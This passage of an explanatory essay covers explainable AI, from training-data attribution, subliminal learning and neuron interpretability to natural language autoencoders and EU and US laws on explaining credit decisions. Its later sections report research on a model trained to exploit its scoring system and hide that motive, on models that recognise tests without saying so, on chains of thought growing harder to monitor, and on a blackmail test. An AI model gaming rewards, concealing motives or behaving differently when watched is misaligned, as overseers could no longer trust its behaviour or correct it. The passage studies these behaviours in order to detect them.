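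He illustrates this with a story that is probably untrue. An army trains a network to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones, but all the photographs show friendly tanks on sunny days and enemy tanks on cloudy ones, so the network learns to recognise the weather. A saliency map might show that the network uses the sky, which is a fact about the algorithm. To understand why this worked in training, one has to look at the photographs. Similarly, the hasty lender's rule fits a pattern in the town where the model learned, but that pattern doesn't hold among the people who apply now.

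Räz's more general classification sorts explanations by what they explain and what they use to explain it. Either can be the dataset, the training procedure, the model or the function it computes, among other things. A saliency map uses the model to explain one output. Answering Anna's question about the size of the penalty means using the dataset and the training procedure to explain the model. Many other combinations are possible. For example, some researchers use the model and its training procedure together to explain why networks do well on new cases.

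Räz also warns that a narrow question can leave out what most needs explaining. An applicant who asks what she should change to get a loan takes the lender's model for granted. It might be better to ask why the lender uses this model when another would have approved her.

### Is the division only practical?

The records produced the model, and the model and Anna's application together produced the refusal, so one might object that this distinction divides a single causal history and that a full explanation has to include everything. Räz accepts that the question "why did she get this output?" covers the whole history if nobody narrows it down. But he denies that reciting the history would explain the output, because it is far too large for anyone to grasp. Páez makes a similar point about the word "explanation". If it means only the causes themselves, known or not, then every output trivially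 has an explanation. People want a true description that somebody can give them.

These replies appeal to the limits of human minds, so the division might still be merely practical. A better reply holds even for someone with unlimited memory. Such a person might know that Anna would have got the loan if she hadn't missed a payment, and also that she would have got it if a certain defaulter's record had been left out of the training data. These facts are about different changes, and neither follows from the other. The objection is right that both belong to a complete causal account, but they are still different explanations.

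It is more persuasive as an objection to drawing a sharp line between the model and its data. Pretrained tabular models such as TabPFN take the lender's old records as part of their input when they score an applicant. Removing a record changes the input if "the trained model" means the network alone, but it changes the training data if the term means the network together with the records. The calculation is the same either way, so anyone explaining such a system has to specify which they mean.

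### An influence that readers can't find in the data

Reading the training data seems an obvious way to find out what a model might have learned from them. In 2025 researchers reported an effect, which they called subliminal learning, that shows how this can fail. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in this way:

1. They instructed one language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
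2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

In one set of experiments, the teacher model had a preference for wolves. Fine-tuning the student model on the teacher's numbers raised the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, although the numbers contained no reference to wolves. Training data can therefore have a large influence even when their content gives no hint of it.

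Predicting this influence requires knowing the training procedure and the model's input as well as the numbers. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and learns a compact correction to them. The effect was usually strongest when the correction was of medium size, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. One student, trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen.

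Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA, but they tested only openly available models. The original experiments found the effect reliably in some of OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning, so the conclusion may not apply to those models.

They also looked for the preference inside the student. Most of the preference for cats or eagles came back when they switched on the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and it almost vanished when they switched the correction on everywhere except at that word. This explains part of the algorithm, and it would be true whatever the training data had been. Someone who found the preference this way still wouldn't know that it came from lists of numbers.

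Auditors may be able to use a model to detect such signals. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) gave a teacher model its preference by adding a steering vector, a list of numbers, to its internal activations. The gradients from the teacher's data were correlated with this vector. But an auditor who doesn't know which preference to look for wouldn't have the vector to compare them with.

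### Tracing part of a model to its data

Anna's question about the penalty combines the two kinds of explanation. The answer would identify the training records that determined the penalty, and the rules show how the penalty affects her score. This is possible because the penalty's meaning is clear. In a large network, researchers first have to find a part whose function they understand.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared in a text and "Ada" comes up again, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely. Chen and colleagues applied the influence formula to the parameters of a single head and replaced the model's output with a measure of how well the head continues such patterns. Each training text's score then estimates how much that text helped the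 head to form.

The highest-scoring texts were full of repetition and included computer code, database entries and strings of nonsense. To test the scores, Chen and colleagues retrained four small models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, over the period when the heads normally appear. Removing the highest-scoring texts, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form faster. Removing or repeating random texts made little difference. Removal thus had the predicted effect, but it did not in Luo and colleagues' experiments with larger, fine-tuned models.

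However, the models trained without these texts eventually developed heads about as strong as those in the other models. In one test, the heads kept improving even when the researchers ignored 95% of the texts. Chen and colleagues call the chosen texts necessary for the heads to develop, but the experiments show only that the texts affect how quickly the heads develop. The scores also leave out indirect effects, such as when a text improves another part of the model that an induction head relies on. For models with one billion and seven billion parameters, the researchers inspected the top texts but did not retrain the models.

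Researchers can often find a direction in a network's internal activations that corresponds to a trait. Kowal and colleagues use one they label "evil". Their method, Concept Influence, estimates how much each training example would strengthen the activation in that direction, whereas an ordinary influence function estimates the example's effect on a particular answer. When a fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge, the ordinary method pointed to themes such as legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence pointed to oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

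To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of half harmless data and half bad data, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. They then removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained. This made the models' answers less malicious, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four mixtures.

It is no faster than the ordinary method, taking 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples. A shortcut that only measures how strongly each example activates the "evil" direction took 57 seconds. This shortcut chose the safest 5% of the conversations in the experiment described earlier. But it sometimes failed completely on a mixture whose bad half was maths problems with mistakes, perhaps because a wrong sum doesn't look malicious. Training on such an example can still make the model more malicious elsewhere, and measuring the example's resemblance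 to the concept before training would miss that.

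## Whether large language models can be made explainable

An induction head is a small part of a language model whose function can be described in one sentence. A language model would be explainable in the strict sense only if a person could follow the rest of its computation as well. Some developers are trying to train models that are easier to understand. Other researchers look for understandable parts inside ordinary models, or produce plain-language descriptions of what a model's internal numbers represent.

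### Removing most of the connections

A neuron in a language model multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and turns the total into a single number, its activation. In an ordinary model each neuron is connected to thousands of others, which makes it hard to trace where an activation came from. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models that lack nearly all of these connections.

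In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers describe keeping only the largest weights in each part of a network after each training step and setting the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually lowered the share they kept, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They report that each neuron then has only a few dozen connections.

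The models learned from Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. In one task, the model has to end a piece of quoted text with the right mark, since Python requires a double quotation mark to close with a double one and a single with a single. To find the part of the model responsible, called a circuit, the researchers froze as many components as they could at their average activations while the model still did the task well. The circuit for quotation marks works like this:

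1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.
2. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's number.
3. The model uses the copied number to choose the matching mark.

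The circuit has twelve components and nine connections. A person can name what each component does and work through the arithmetic, so the circuit is decomposable and simulatable. It does the task almost perfectly with the rest of the model frozen, and the model does badly without it.

The researchers also predicted mistakes by reading a circuit. One model has to decide whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. Its circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the signal should fade as the list gets longer. As predicted, the model started to close long nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar method.

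These are favourable cases. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day examining each by hand. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks the type of data a variable holds. Even the main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, only nine of which belong to the quotation task.

A sparse model's circuits are about a sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well, but the sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes a model easier to read but worse at predicting text. Making the model larger improved both readability and prediction, but the researchers have not yet kept models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think models of this type are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones,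 and that capable models may do complex tasks "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description".

An alternative is to use a sparse model to study an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained the two together, with translators that convert the activations of one into those of the other at each layer. The sparse model is a surrogate that has to match the ordinary model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

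### A layer of named concepts

Guide Labs, a startup, says that a much larger model can be interpretable without losing much ability. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), it announced a language model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens that can trace any token it generates back to the input, to concepts people understand and to its training data. The company says the model performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Its paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, reports that the training method worked across a thousandfold range of computing power, and that larger models' internal representations were easier to match with human concepts. In June 2026 Guide Labs opened Clarity, a platform where invited users can explore the model's explanations.

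This only appears to contradict OpenAI's experience, because the two companies make different things readable. OpenAI's circuits cover every step from the input to the output. According to a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, Steerling's concepts come in just before the output, after an otherwise ordinary network has processed the input.

Suppose Anna's lender used Steerling, and the model refused her application, with "missed payment" as the main concept behind the refusal. Guide Labs says that people can turn concepts up or down without retraining, so the clerk could turn this one down and see whether the answer changed. If it did, the concept affected the answer. But the clerk could not see how the earlier layers turned Anna's application into a strong signal for the missed payment and a weak one for her income. Rudin's bird classifier has the same limitation, because only its last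 step is readable.

The forum post raises a more serious worry, that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. Turning the concepts up and down to see whether the decisions change is a good test of this. But a concept could pass the test and still have a misleading label. For example, the number labelled "missed payment" might also reflect where the applicant lives.

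Outsiders can carry out some of these tests. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige describes running Steerling on a local machine. The public software includes tools for tracing outputs to concepts and to the input, but it doesn't directly support tracing outputs to training data. Guide Labs asks people who want this to get in touch. The company's paper describes correcting an output by retrieving "similar training data", but a document can resemble an output without having influenced it.

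### Reading the neurons of ordinary models

Researchers had largely given up on reading ordinary language models neuron by neuron, because many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to use each neuron to represent several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore studied features instead of neurons. They found these features by training a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the first model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list.

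In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the AI company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that this was mostly unnecessary. The neuron that responded to cats and cars turned out to detect a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Other neurons seem to start detecting related text as they learn. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

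A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each direction, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

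The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several. Cammarata acknowledges this problem and says the essay gives a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

Goodfire's companion paper from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its groups of neurons for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Given only this description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

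Random text is an easy comparison because, if a neuron responds to Colorado, a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from a random passage than from one about Utah. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. The predicted activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron helps a model name both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, since some concern software and others the Bible, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the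 time or less. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model as sparse autoencoder features.

A plausible label is, on its own, weak evidence of what a neuron does. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many interpretability methods can similarly produce convincing explanations of networks whose parameters are random. Switching neurons off and using labels to predict their activations are better tests, because a label that merely sounds right is unlikely to pass them.

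Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also found that the neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually not as well as classifiers trained for the purpose. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

Other researchers doubt that Cammarata's essay changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Potts had defended the field a year earlier in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). The essay's companion paper, which came out after his criticism, answers the charge that the idea is a hunch by testing it on a real model. That test doesn't settle whether readable neurons make a whole model easier to understand.

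According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings. That could be true even if somebody could say what 90% of the model's neurons do. Similarly, someone who knows that Anna's score depends on income, missed payments and the age of the account can't calculate it without knowing how many points each is worth.

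### From readable parts to a whole answer

Following how a model produced one token requires knowing which neurons mattered and how they combined. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) estimated how many neurons this involves by measuring how many each of 23 open models has to keep for each token if its prediction error may rise by at most 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's paper.

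| Family of models | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to produce a token, but the number still rises because they have so many more. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grows 36-fold. At ten seconds per neuron, a person working nonstop would need about 33 days to go through the 286,000 neurons behind a single token, and 27 years for a 300-token answer. They would then know what each neuron does, but would still have to trace the connections between them.

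inneratom-ai also questions how far Goodfire's result extends, because Goodfire's test left out one group of neurons that is active for every token. When inneratom-ai included that group, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons, compared with 7.8% in the groups Goodfire tested. The study is a small team's first post on the subject, and it measures only how many neurons matter, not whether their descriptions are right.

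A neuron can also matter without making a visible difference when someone switches it off. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, though those neurons mostly represent related concepts. Suppose a lender's language model refuses Anna a loan, and a researcher finds a neuron that responds to missed payments and makes the word "refuse" more likely. If the model still refuses her with that neuron off, a missed payment may still have been the reason, because other neurons could be carrying the same information.

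A description that works on ordinary text may still fail on unusual inputs. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers originally wanted to reverse engineer language models to explain harmful behaviour and anticipate it in unexpected situations. Goodfire's paper describes a neuron that mostly responds to Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes, which someone who had seen only the common cases would not expect.

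### Whether help from a machine should count

No person could work for 27 years on one answer, but AI agents already write descriptions of neurons, and they could also trace the connections and summarise the result. Whether a reader of the summary has followed the computation depends on what the agents do for them.

When an agent reads 286,000 neurons and returns a page of text, that page is a post-hoc explanation, and its reader needs some evidence that it is faithful. The agent has to decide what to leave out, and its descriptions of single neurons are only roughly right. By contrast, a clerk who applies a logistic regression with a calculator can still follow the model, because the clerk knows what the calculator does and can redo any step by hand. Mathematicians also accept long computer-checked proofs, even if nobody has read them in full, because the rules for checking each line are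 short and exact.

A reasonable standard would be that people can pick any step in the summary, see the calculation behind it, and check that what the machine left out would not have changed the answer. The quotation circuit comes close to meeting it. A program found most of the circuit by discarding the parts the task didn't need, but a person can read what remains, and the researchers tested that it does the task with the rest of the model frozen. Even a complete circuit for a large model's loan decision or essay might be far too big to read. Gao and colleagues expect that understanding complex behaviour may require automated help.

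*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. The team's main aim used to be a full understanding of how neural networks work, broken down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because developers need to investigate models that have already misbehaved. Partial explanations can help in such investigations.

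### Turning activations into sentences

One of Anthropic's methods is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May. It produces a description in English of the activations at one layer of a model for one token. It consists of two modified copies of the model. The first turns the list of activations, h, into a text. The second sees only this text and tries to reconstruct the list. Training adjusts both copies to reduce

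‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The idea is that a text from which one can recover the activations must contain much of the information in them. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activations and 1 means a perfect reconstruction, the trained versions scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Text can score well under this formula without being true, or even readable. In some early experiments the text turned into gibberish while the score kept improving, evidently because the two copies could pass information in a form people can't read. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the copies on summaries written by another model, then penalised them for straying too far from ordinary text.

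The descriptions contain real information. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabbed a carrot, the description at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the word. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. The model then changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. An early version of the model also sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that it represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

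The descriptions also contain mistakes. One included the false claim that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". People can catch an error like this by reading the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model was representing internally in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, and that false claims usually had the right general theme. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and check important findings by other methods.

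In another test, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor with access to the descriptions, but not to the training data, found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% when it used other tools.

The descriptions are useful, but they don't let anyone follow a computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the part that writes them "fundamentally a black box, non-mechanistic method". It can infer things that the activations don't contain, and it can't show how the model combines information from layer to layer or what algorithm it uses. For example, a reader learns that "rabbit" was present at the end of the line, but not how the network chose it. The method also generates several hundred tokens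 of text for every token it examines.

### A model's stated reasons

Users of a chatbot can ask it for its reasons without any access to its activations. The model may explain its answer afterwards, or it may write out its reasoning first, in what researchers call a chain of thought. A language model reads its own earlier text as it writes, so a chain of thought becomes part of the input for the answer and can affect it, while an explanation written afterwards cannot. Neither kind of text shows the calculations that produced each of its words.

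Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists an October 2025 study that found signs that models can report on their internal states. In their work on autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the same result, saying that models can sometimes report the content of a signal that researchers inserted into their activations. Because these reports are only sometimes right, they need checking before anyone relies on them.

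Chains of thought have helped detect problems such as deception, but OpenAI warned in 2025 that relying on them completely would be "a brittle strategy". Newer models support the warning. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

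The autoencoders give an idea of what such text can leave out. Developers test models in simulated situations, and the results may mislead them if a model behaves differently in a test. In 16 sets of tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 represented the situation as a test. In ten of the sets, the autoencoders' descriptions contained such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Anthropic reports such signs for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

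These percentages are not exact, because the descriptions can be wrong. But the signs became more common when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and tended to be rarer when the prompts looked more realistic. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, however, the model mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

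If a chatbot tells Anna that it refused her loan application because of a missed payment, the lender can test this explanation with a counterfactual by asking the model several times about the same application without the missed payment. If the refusals continue, the stated reason is at best incomplete.

### Which uses of the label fit

All of these approaches count as explainable AI in the broad sense, at least to some extent. Far less qualifies in the strict sense.

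| Approach | What a person can follow | Sense of "explainable AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse models | A few complete circuits for simple tasks | Strict for those circuits, broad for the model as a whole |
| Steerling-8B | How named concepts affect the output, if the labels are accurate | Broad, and strict at most for the last step |
| Descriptions of neurons | What single neurons respond to and contribute | Broad |
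| Natural language autoencoders | None of the computation | Broad and post-hoc |
| A model's stated reasons | None of the calculations behind each token | Broad, when tests support the reasons |

No current large language model is explainable as a whole in the strict sense. But the results on neurons suggest that ordinary models may be hard to explain more because they have so many parts and connections than because each part is obscure. This matters because machines can do some of the work of explaining many parts, whereas more work wouldn't help if the parts had no meaning that anyone could state.

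Developers are also in a much better position than users to explain a model, because neuron descriptions and autoencoders require access to its activations, which the developers of most commercial models don't share. Outsiders can apply both methods to open models, and Anthropic has released autoencoders for several of them.

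## What the law requires to be explained

Few developers share a model's activations or training data by choice, so what outsiders can learn often depends on what the law makes companies disclose. Some legal duties concern the algorithm, either its general logic or a single decision. Others concern the training data. These are the main ones in the European Union and the United States as of December 2026:

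| Duty | What a company has to explain or disclose | Who receives it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 15(1)(h) | The logic of an automated decision and its result | The affected person | 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | How to interpret a high-risk system's output | The organisation using the system | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role in one decision, and the decision's main elements | The affected person | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until December 2027 |
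| US Regulation B | The principal reasons for refusing credit | The applicant | 1970s |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | A summary of the content used for training | The public | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models |
| California's AB 2013 | A description of the training datasets | The public | 1 January 2026 |

### A refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation of the decision, which the regulation mentions only in a recital, part of its non-binding introductory text. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that the right exists.

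The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked how, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The agency sent nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done its duty.

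CK challenged the city's decision in court, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed four things:

1. The data about CK that went into the score.
2. The mathematical formula.
3. The value the formula gave her for each factor.
4. The ranges within which different data get the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of the scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. With all this information, she could have recalculated her own score, much as SCHUFA's customers now can.

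The Court of Justice defined the right differently, holding that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The complexity of the calculations did not excuse the agency from giving an explanation. The judges added that an account of how far different data about CK would have changed her result might be enough, but they left that decision to the Vienna court. Such an account is close to a counterfactual explanation.

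A formula can still be a good explanation under the ruling. Anna's three rules are a formula, and her lender could print them in a letter that most people would understand. The judges' objection applies much better to a neural network, since she would learn almost nothing from a list of its parameters.

The explanation must also describe what was "actually applied". The score CK received didn't match the assessment that had lost her the contract, and the judges held that the agency would have to explain any such difference. A chatbot that gave Anna a sensible reason for refusing her would therefore not satisfy the ruling if it hadn't used that reason, though Anna might have no way to find out. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian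 law had generally refused access in trade secret cases, and the judges ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

Under the GDPR, Anna could find out which of her data the lender used and how they led to the refusal. The three rules would be enough of an explanation, and a statement that she would have got the loan without the missed payment might be too. But she has this right only if the decision was fully automated. It would still count as fully automated if a clerk only typed in her details, but might not if a manager seriously reconsidered each case. The lender doesn't avoid the duty to explain by buying the score from an agency. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's commentary, notes that under an earlier ruling about SCHUFA, an agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

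The Vienna court had also asked whether CK could learn where the score's parameters came from. The ruling covers how the agency used her data to reach a result, but doesn't mention the records behind the parameters. A lawyer might argue that the parameters' origin is one of the "principles" of the score, but the ruling gives little support for this. If Anna had borrowed from the lender before, she could use the GDPR's general right of access to get a copy of her old record. She would still not know how much it had influenced the model, and she would have no general right to see other customers' records.

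### The AI Act and its postponed dates

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's credit. Article 13 requires the makers of these systems to supply instructions and to design the systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Interpreting an output requires much less than following the computation behind it. The decision-maker in Zednik's example, who has learned that 0.794 means a fairly high risk, can interpret the output of a model that nobody understands. Anna gets nothing directly from Article 13, because the instructions are for the lender.

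Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted less than a month before that date, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review.

Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, is more useful to Anna. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must consider these harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions in which a human took part, so a lender couldn't avoid it by having a manager sign every refusal. It applies only where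 other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. For Anna, it would probably mean learning that the lender relied on the score and that her missed payment was the main element, but the wording doesn't entitle her to the number of points.

It is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 yet, as the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. Article 86 itself seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers only three sections of the Act's Chapter III and Article 86 is in a later chapter. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, another law firm's summary, notes that dates the amendments don't mention stay the same.

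Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. Its current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, applies the Act to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.) This limit affects every credit-scoring system in use in December 2026, so Anna probably can't rely on Article 86 now. If her lender made no significant design changes after December 2027, she might never be able to. She could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the uses in Annex III, which the Act already lists, but that doesn't address the wording of Article 111.

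### Specific reasons in American credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender can't just write that Anna failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, doesn't require a set number of reasons, so a letter to Anna could name only the missed payment.

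The US act requires explanations for a different purpose than the GDPR does. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the act's 1976 legislative history, which described the "educational benefit" of learning that the problem was, for example, a recent change of job. The European judges saw explanations mainly as a way to help people contest decisions. The words "missed payment" might teach Anna to pay on time. To contest the refusal, she would also need to know which payment the lender had on record, and it would help to know that no income could have made up for it.

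The official interpretation of Regulation B suggests ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a score. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants. In the population assumed earlier for SHAP, the average applicant gets 1 point for income, −0.6 for missed payments and 0.6 for the age of the account. Anna gets 2, −3 and 1. She is below average only on missed payments, and the gap of 2.4 points equals the size of that factor's SHAP value. Another acceptable method compares her with applicants who only just passed. Two lenders with the same model could therefore both comply while giving different reasons for the same applicant.

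Lenders must disclose the actual reasons for a refusal even if the link to creditworthiness "may not be clear to the applicant", according to a CFPB statement quoted by CDIA, a trade association for companies that handle consumer data. If moving house was a principal reason for a refusal, an American lender would have to tell that to the person who asked SCHUFA's critics what a flat had to do with finances. The lender would not have to explain why moving house predicts default, or which past customers' records the prediction was based on.

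Two CFPB circulars explained how these rules apply to machine learning. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) allowed lenders to use the checklist of common reasons in the bureau's sample forms only if the reasons they tick are specific and were the principal reasons for the refusal.

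The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other documents. CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives general grounds, such as reducing the burden on companies, and describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". It doesn't say that either circular got the law wrong. The duty to explain rests on Regulation B rather than on guidance, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the act, the regulation and the official interpretation all stayed the same, so courts can still reach the same conclusions. In July 2026, National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reported that the agency still holds lenders to their disclosure duties when they use machine learning.

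The loss of the circulars may matter less than weaker enforcement. In the withdrawal notice, the bureau announced that it was cutting its own enforcement to what the law strictly requires. Regulation B has also changed. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, it has had no "effects test" since 21 July 2026. Under that test, a policy could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than others, even if the lender didn't intend this. The main changes Cooley lists don't affect the duty to give reasons, but they make some reasons less useful. An applicant might learn that a lender marked her down because she hadn't lived at her address for long, but be unable to use Regulation B to argue that this harms immigrants more than others.

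### What the training data were

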